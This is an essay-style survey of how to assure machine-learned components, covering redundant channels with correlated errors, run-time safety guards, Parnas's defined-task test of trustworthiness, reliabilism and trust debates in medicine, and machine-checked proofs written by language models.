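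Two channels can fail together because some inputs are hard for both, as with radiologists and their software. They can also share a part without anyone realizing it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that both used the same table of status codes. The two checks could never disagree about a code, so comparing them could not reveal the errors in the table.

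Evidence suggests that neural networks also make correlated errors, though it is weaker for perception. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) studied image-recognition networks and concluded that engineers cannot assume their errors are independent, even if the networks use different sources of data. Its results were preliminary and did not cover physically different sensors such as cameras and radar. For language models, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites studies in which correlated errors limited the benefit of majority votes. If the errors of perception networks also become more correlated as the networks improve, redundancy could help a newer, better pair of channels less than an older pair.

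Engineers can look for shared misses by testing both channels on the same difficult scenes. Such tests can reveal a large overlap fairly quickly but, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave, cannot feasibly show that the overlap is tiny.

### Small domains with their own guards

A guard is easier to assure if it only has to work in narrow conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby propose giving a car several simple guards, each for a small operating domain (a "micro-ODD") such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. In heavy traffic, a radar that triggers the brakes might be enough. On an open highway, another guard could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car earlier.

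If all these guards ran at once, their false alarms would add up, so a selector would switch on only the one suited to the conditions. But a selector that misclassified a highway as a city street could switch off the guard the car needed. Bloomfield and Rushby think that recognising the domain is simple enough for a learned component to do with adequate assurance. This is plausible for telling a highway from a city street, but less plausible for recognising a sudden bank of fog or a work zone that starts around a bend.

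### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add a detector that recognises inputs unlike the training data and triggers the backup. The detector may examine the component's outputs or internal values, or developers may train the component to report its own confidence.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. These detectors depend on the training data to define what is familiar, so a gap or bias in the data can cause errors in both the component and its detector. Some detection methods also reduce the component's accuracy. Adelard adds that a confidence score is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not use it as a probability in reliability calculations.

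Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. The detector may also fail to catch the learned component's mistakes on inputs that look ordinary.

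Cofer gave his detector the less critical job of helping to decide whether the network could take over again after the guard had slowed or stopped the aircraft. If the detector was wrong, the other monitors were still measuring the aircraft's position. Adelard suggests replacing a vague condition with one that ordinary instruments can check. For example, the operator of an indoor robot could install lamps and a light meter, so that nobody has to judge from the images whether they are too dark.

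### False alarms and unsafe stops

A guard that checks a car ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raised a false alarm once in a million checks, the car would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would make 36,000 false stops a day. If 1 in 10,000 of those led to a rear-end collision, the guard would cause three or four crashes a day. It would still be worth having if it prevented more harm than that, but a designer could only tell by counting the crashes it causes as well as those it prevents.

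Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. Designers face a similar choice with two channels. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer obstacles than with one channel but has nearly twice as many false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but with the figures used earlier, where the channels share a tenth of their misses, the car would fail to brake for 1.9 obstacles in 1,000 instead of 0.1. Ford required its camera and radar to agree.

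The main software also has to allow for the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safe manoeuvre can still trigger the emergency brake, so the main software must choose a less efficient one instead. This makes it harder to design the layers separately, although separate design is one way to keep their failures from overlapping.

Stopping is also not always safe, even on the ground, because an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of another. Cofer's guard could therefore order the aircraft either to slow down or to halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates, so some stops turn out to be unnecessary. The F-16 guard turns or levels off, which suits an aircraft in open sky. Designers of driverless cars have a harder choice, because a sudden stop may be right when a pedestrian is ahead but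 wrong on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. To choose well, the guard would need to perceive the car's surroundings, which would require some of the learned perception that its designers had hoped to leave out.

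## Whether performing a well-defined task should be the test of trustworthiness

Tests, proofs and guards all start from a statement of what a device must do. Parnas wanted people to judge machines by such statements instead of asking whether the machines are intelligent. He argued that nobody can answer "Is this program intelligent?", because nobody has defined intelligence in measurable terms. Engineers can measure, though, whether a computer keeps a car a safe distance behind another.

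Parnas had been making this case long before his 2017 column. In *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (1988) criticised the field's vague terms, its exaggerated claims and its "cut and try" methods, which he thought would not lead to trustworthy products. He concluded that ordinary systematic analysis could solve many of the problems AI researchers were attacking with rules of thumb. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, slides for a talk in Montreal, Parnas (2018) condensed the argument into commandments for engineers.

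### Parnas's reading of Turing

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described the imitation game, in which questioners try to tell a person from a machine by their answers. In his Communications of the ACM column, Parnas denies that Turing meant the game as a test of machine intelligence, though people often call it one. Turing considered "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a question that an experiment could answer. Parnas reasons that a meaningless question cannot be equivalent to a scientific one, so winning the game shows only that a machine can do so.

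This reading is probably too strict. Turing called his new question "closely related" to the old one, and predicted in the same paper that educated people would one day speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Eliza, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in the mid-1960s, better supports Parnas's conclusion. It imitated a psychotherapist who echoes the patient's words. Some users believed they were dealing with a person. Others knew it was a machine and still wanted to consult it, although it had no information about anything they discussed.

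The imitation game has clear rules and a measurable result, so it meets Parnas's standard for a scientific question. He still thought researchers who tried to win it were wasting their time, because users need machines for work that people can't do, won't do or do badly. So a task has to be both well defined and useful.

### The drawing program and the rule for heuristics

Parnas's main technical objection was to heuristics, rules of thumb that come from experience and have no theory behind them. He argued that people can use them fairly safely because most people will ignore a rule when following it would be stupid, but a computer will follow it anyway.

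In the late 1960s Parnas sat on the committee for a doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and text. A user drew shapes on a screen with a light pen and typed questions such as "Is there a triangle inside a rectangle?" The program did well when its author demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found examples that made it fail. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who had supervised the thesis, replied, "The system was not designed for antagonistic users."

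Simon had a point. A research prototype doesn't have to withstand abuse, and examples chosen to break a program don't show how often it would fail in ordinary use. But a demonstration doesn't show that either, since the demonstrator can avoid the cases that fail. Nobody could have told a well-meaning user which drawings to avoid. In the slides, Parnas says that engineers must know when a device cannot be trusted and must tell its users.

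The computer scientists Allen Newell and Robert Floyd disagreed about another thesis for a similar reason. The thesis described an AI program that generated parsers, the parts of compilers that break programs into their components. Newell admired the program because it solved a practical problem. Floyd objected that nobody could say which grammars it could handle, and said he could prove that older mathematical methods handled more.

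Parnas accepts heuristics under two conditions:

- The specification allows several acceptable answers, and the heuristic only picks one of them or decides the order in which to show them.
- The heuristic only speeds up a search that will either find an answer or establish that none exists.

A navigation program that ranks several acceptable routes meets the first condition. A verification tool that uses a heuristic to choose which part of a neural network to examine next meets the second, because a bad choice wastes time but cannot make a false property look true. The slides' rule for both cases is that the correctness of the result must not depend on the heuristic making the right choice.

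Parnas counts machine learning as heuristic because it may fail in unusual situations. A run-time guard can bring a learned component closer to meeting the first condition by blocking unsafe actions and letting the component choose among the rest. If the brakes depend on camera software to find a stopped car, the software meets neither condition, because the result is wrong when it misses the car.

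### A defined task, a good record and a known mechanism

Near the end of the column, Parnas writes, "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works." Here he asks for more than he does in his question about the speed of a car, because a test could show that a computer keeps a safe distance without revealing how. Parnas wants a device to have a defined task, demonstrated performance and an understood mechanism, and a device can meet some of these three demands without meeting the others.

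| Device | Defined task | Demonstrated performance | Understood mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following-distance rule, with accurate measurements | Yes | Yes, by proof | Yes |
| Dupchak's penny-matching box | Yes | Only against players who did not know how it worked | Yes |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Yes, but not the one hospitals needed | Good in Epic's tests, poor in Michigan | No |
| Waymo's taxis | In part | Strong for serious crashes | In part |
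| Eliza | No | It convinced some users | Yes |

Dupchak's box shows why Parnas cared about the mechanism. Its excellent record against opponents who did not know how it worked did not carry over to those who did.

The San Antonio crash is a more serious example. Someone who knew that the Ford's cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed could have predicted the danger better than someone whose only evidence was the car's 11,000 miles.

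The useful thing to know about a device is when it will fail. A driver can know that their car's cruise control will not brake for a stationary vehicle without knowing how its camera software recognises vehicles. Complete access to a mechanism can also be useless, as it is with the adjustable values of a neural network.

It also matters who has that knowledge. Few drivers can explain how their anti-lock brakes work, but it would be unreasonable to forbid them to rely on the brakes. Parnas seems mainly to have had designers in mind. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a set of letters in Communications of the ACM about the column and other articles, he replied that his concern was programs designed by AI methods "rather than based on solid mathematical models". On that reading, a driver may rely on brakes she does not understand, as long as engineers understand them and have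 told her their limits.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Even this weaker demand looks too strong in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (Alex John London, 2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still do not know exactly why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Trials showed that the drugs worked, and many patients would have suffered needlessly if doctors had waited to understand the mechanism.

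A drug trial also tests a well-defined question, such as whether patients who take the drug have fewer relapses than similar patients who do not. So medicine supports Parnas's demands for a defined task and demonstrated performance, but counts against the demand for an understood mechanism.

Evidence about a drug carries over to new patients better than evidence about a learned component carries over to new hospitals. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, and that composition does not change overnight. The first Epic sepsis model, by contrast, did worse at some hospitals than at others. But drugs can also fail badly outside the conditions of their trials. Doctors in the late 1950s gave thalidomide to pregnant women without adequate evidence about its effect on the fetus, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects.

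Knowing how a device works therefore matters most when the device will meet conditions that its tests did not cover. The statistics of testing support this view, because predictions far beyond past operation depend mostly on prior confidence in the device, and much of that confidence has to come from understanding how the device works.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Some philosophers hold that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without understanding how it produced them. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this view for computer simulations, under the name computational reliabilism. They accept that simulations are "epistemically opaque", meaning that no person or group could follow all the steps of the calculation. But they argue that a researcher may still believe a simulation's results if the process that produced them gives trustworthy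 results most of the time.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe that a dose is right because the program is reliable, and they judge its reliability from four indicators:

- Verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
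- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, for example, a poor simplification.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- The judgement of experts.

They also argue that explaining how a system reaches its answers would not settle whether to trust it. If a second program highlights the parts of a skin image that supposedly led the first to diagnose cancer, the user now has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good reason to be wary of attractive pictures, but explanations can still be useful. If the second program highlights a ruler at the edge of the photograph, a researcher can cover the ruler and see whether the diagnosis changes. Checks like this can give explanations a track record of their own.

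Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They first say that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. If they mean the later statement, they are closer to Parnas than their title suggests. In a later chapter, Durán extends the approach to algorithms more generally and contrasts it with justifications that depend on showing an algorithm's internal workings.

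### Objections to reliabilism

Being right most of the time is a weak standard for a dangerous device. Suppose a program that calculates chemotherapy doses gives the right dose 999 times in 1,000 and ten times the right dose once. A hospital that used it 5,000 times a year could expect five tenfold overdoses a year. The program is reliable in the everyday sense, and a doctor who trusts any one of its doses will nearly always be right, but no hospital should use it without checking every dose.

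The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a similar objection about serious errors that are too rare to affect the statistics. He thinks that if a program that identifies criminal suspects is almost always right but accuses one innocent person, people have grounds to stop calling it reliable. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. The engineers' definition of dependability avoids much of the problem because it limits the severity of failures as well as their frequency.

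Another difficulty is choosing which record to use. The second Epic sepsis model did worse among patients admitted through the emergency department than across all visits. A doctor treating such a patient should use the result for emergency admissions, but the result for a still narrower group might differ. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every output belongs to many classes, and the process may be reliable for some but not others. Durán and Jongsma accept part of this when they note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A stated operational design domain helps by fixing the class in advance, so the reliabilist also needs a defined task.

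Other critics ask who is accountable for the result. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people responsible for a system must justify believing its results rather than assume they are correct, since an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees a gap in how scientists depend on each other when they use opaque programs. A biologist who cannot check a colleague's statistics can trust the colleague, who is accountable for them. But when an opaque program does part of the work, there may be no one who can answer for that part.

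Durán and Jongsma reply to a similar worry about doctors by pointing out that doctors already operate MRI scanners they do not fully understand, and remain responsible for using them. But physicists and engineers understand MRI scanners and can say which implants or movements will spoil an image. Even the developers of a large neural network may not be able to give the equivalent warning.

A reliable result also does not settle what a doctor should do. In an example from Durán and Jongsma, a program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the program and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability can justify believing a result but not, by itself, acting on it.

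### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The word "trustworthy" is also disputed. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, because trust belongs to relationships between agents with motives and responsibilities. A patient would feel betrayed if she found out that her doctor did not care whether she recovered, but a scanner that breaks may harm and anger her without betraying her. Hatherley worries that patients who have to rely on AI for medical decisions may lose some of the trust they now have in clinicians.

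Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2021) reply in *Trust does not need to be human* that Hatherley has assumed a definition of trust that only people can satisfy. They define trusting a medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control. In a survey of this debate, Durán uses the term "extra factor" for whatever trust is supposed to add to reliance. For Hatherley this factor concerns the trusted party's motives, while for Ferrario and colleagues it concerns how the user behaves.

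Engineers can accept either definition, but the one Ferrario and colleagues use is more convenient for studying safety, because an observer can measure how closely someone monitors a device. By this definition, a Level 2 driver who reads the navigation screen trusts the car, and anyone can then ask whether the car deserves that trust. Hatherley's definition is a useful reminder that a machine cannot take the blame. Parnas agreed, saying in his slides that designers, sellers and users need ethics but machines do not, and that the right question is whether it is moral to use this machine in this situation.

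Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to Parnas's proposal. They hold that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract might be that a program finds tumours as accurately as a specialist, or that it ignores a patient's race. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep it, even if it can keep no other. Trust is warranted if it results from this ability rather than from something else, such as a confident tone.

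In this account, warranted trust can come from a known mechanism, when people see that the system reasons in a way they consider sound, or from a good record, when they rely on evaluations of its results. Neither source is required, but a contract is, because without one there is nothing for either source to support.

The definition of warranted trust also suggests an experiment in which researchers secretly make a device worse. If users' trust depends on how well the device works, they should then trust it less. A radiologist who never learns which cancers her software missed would probably keep trusting it long after it got worse, which would suggest that her trust did not depend on how well it worked, even if the software had deserved that trust at the start.

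### Tasks that resist definition

Some of the tasks people most want machines to do, such as recognising a vehicle in a camera image, have no exact definition. The difficulty is deeper in medicine, where doctors sometimes disagree about whether a patient has an illness, or whether the illness exists at all. A program's answer in such a case cannot count as right or wrong until somebody settles the dispute.

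One reply is to define the outcome and leave the method open. Nobody has fully specified what Waymo's perception software must recognise, but anyone can count how often its cars injure people. This makes the complete driving service easier to judge than the perception software. But the count only becomes informative after many miles, and engineers who want to find a fault before it hurts anyone still need to specify what each part should do.

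Requiring a well-defined task can also lead developers to choose one because it is easy to define. Epic's first sepsis model did fairly well at a measurable task, but hospitals needed a different one. Parnas's test would not have exposed this mistake unless somebody had also asked whether the defined task met the hospitals' needs.

He preferred to change the problem, as the engineers did when they had workers hand their tools to the robot. Where that is impossible, as on city streets, a sensible compromise is to define as much of the task as possible and give the rest to a person or to a part whose errors cannot do much harm.

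### How Parnas's technical claims have fared

CAPTCHAs are distorted letters that websites used to keep out programs. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) that a neural network read the hardest category of one widely used CAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. Parnas was therefore already out of date when he wrote in 2017 that CAPTCHAs worked well because nobody had solved character recognition.

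He also wrote that conventional programs were generally more efficient than neural networks, and that there was no reason to believe an artificial brain was a practical way to solve problems. For recognising objects in photographs, the evidence had contradicted this since 2012. That year, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network whose five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images in a large competition, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks have since become the standard method for such tasks.

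His claim that neural networks cannot do anything that conventional computers cannot do remains true, but it proves little because neural networks normally run on conventional computers. The practical question is whether anyone could write the program without training it, and nobody has managed to do so for recognising pedestrians.

He was right about problems that have a good mathematical solution. His slides give the example of a maze, which standard algorithms solve better than a program that imitates people. The column describes a heating system that engineers based on a model of heat flow through the whole building, including the effect of sunlight. It kept temperatures steadier and used less energy than an AI program that monitored individual rooms. But a network can have advantages even where a conventional solution exists. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks needed far less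 memory than the table of advice.

These mistakes weaken Parnas's advice to avoid AI more than they weaken his test. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with the help of software whose reasoning nobody fully understands. A health service that rejected the software for that reason would have found fewer. The trial also provided the kind of evidence Parnas asked for, since it measured performance on a defined task. An accuracy of 99.8%, or one error in 500, is easily good enough to defeat a CAPTCHA but far too low for a car's brakes.

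### General-purpose models

Parnas wrote about programs that each had one job. A general-purpose language model has no particular job, so asking whether it performs its task makes no sense until someone specifies the task.

His test can still apply to each use. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters might require every letter to list all the drugs in the patient's record, with the right doses. It could then measure how often the letters meet this requirement without needing to know whether the model is intelligent.

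If trustworthiness is judged task by task, each use needs its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 letters, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 letters without finding one. Twenty such uses would take 60,000 checks, and strictly, the hospital would have to repeat them for each new version of the model. Users will also find uses that nobody has tested.

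Defenders of general models can argue that judging a model only by its performance on one well-defined task ignores relevant evidence, since a model that does well on hundreds of different tasks will probably do fairly well on the next one. This is a fair reason to try the model on a new task, but not to skip testing it there, because a good average over many tasks can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

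Parnas's exemption for harmless personal assistants is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The same person may ask it for a birthday poem and then for the highest safe dose of a painkiller. Whether a wrong answer could cause harm depends on the request, so nobody can declare the whole product harmless.

### Output that anyone can check

For some tasks, people can ignore how a machine works because they can check each result. Someone who can try a new key in the lock does not need to understand how the locksmith cut it. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes this argument for mathematical proofs about software. A language model may write an invalid proof, but a proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, so experts can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine the model.

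In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem showed that this works at a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work began with fuzz tests, which programmers use to find bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs; the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes, for example, has more than 150 million digits.

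According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each fuzz test into a statement that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote proofs for 239 such programs, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks.

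OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need nearly six years to finish them, but nobody has to read them because the checker has verified every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

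Human experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with some 8,700 lines of code. Comparing that with the new proofs is not quite fair, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that the code doesn't crash. A program that exited immediately on every input would also meet that requirement. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to a published standard.

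Claude's part in this fits the rule in Parnas's slides. It is a heuristic that guesses at proofs, and the correctness of an accepted proof does not depend on how good its guesses are. It does not quite meet the second condition in his column, which requires a search that will either find an answer or establish that there is none, because Claude sometimes found no proof and this did not show that the program was faulty. Anthropic published the specifications of some programs for which Claude had failed to find a proof.

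His statement that we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works needs a small change to cover this case. People need to understand the checker and the statement it checked, but not the machine that wrote the proof or even the proof itself. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines that no human has read. Six checkers accepted the proof. Durán contrasts algorithms with mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can and often do survey for themselves, but the contrast is much weaker for proofs of this length.

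### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked a language model to translate a deliberately wrong step of algebra into a form that a computer could check. The step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation required x to be a whole number, but no whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5. Any conclusion follows logically from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

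Mistakes like this are common when AI writes the statements as well as the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, cite a study of graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5% of an AI agent's translated statements were in valid form but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. In other tests they cite, leading models' descriptions of real software systems were nearly all grammatical but scored only about 46% for matching the code. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with mathematical papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

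The October 2026 proofs were less exposed to this problem because the statements came from existing fuzz tests, and the proofs were about the compiled program, not an AI's description of it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar project for the processors in most ordinary computers. Working on compiled code also avoids having to assume that the compiler was free of bugs.

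The researchers' proofs assume a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that they leave out problems from programs that do several things at once, from libraries loaded while a program runs, and from hardware that malfunctions. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests exercised.

Ordinary testing can reduce some of the remaining doubt. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it followed a formal description of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known unusual cases. This comparison tested whether the formal description matched real Python, which the proof could not establish.

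Checking helps most when it is much easier than doing the work. A computer can easily check a proof, or whether a planned path stays a safe distance from obstacles at known positions. It has no comparable way to check a camera system's report that the lane ahead is empty, because that requires observing the road again, and the second observation can miss the same stopped car as the first. Proofs that are easy to produce could therefore make a car's brake controller and much of its guard more dependable without making its camera software better at detecting obstacles.
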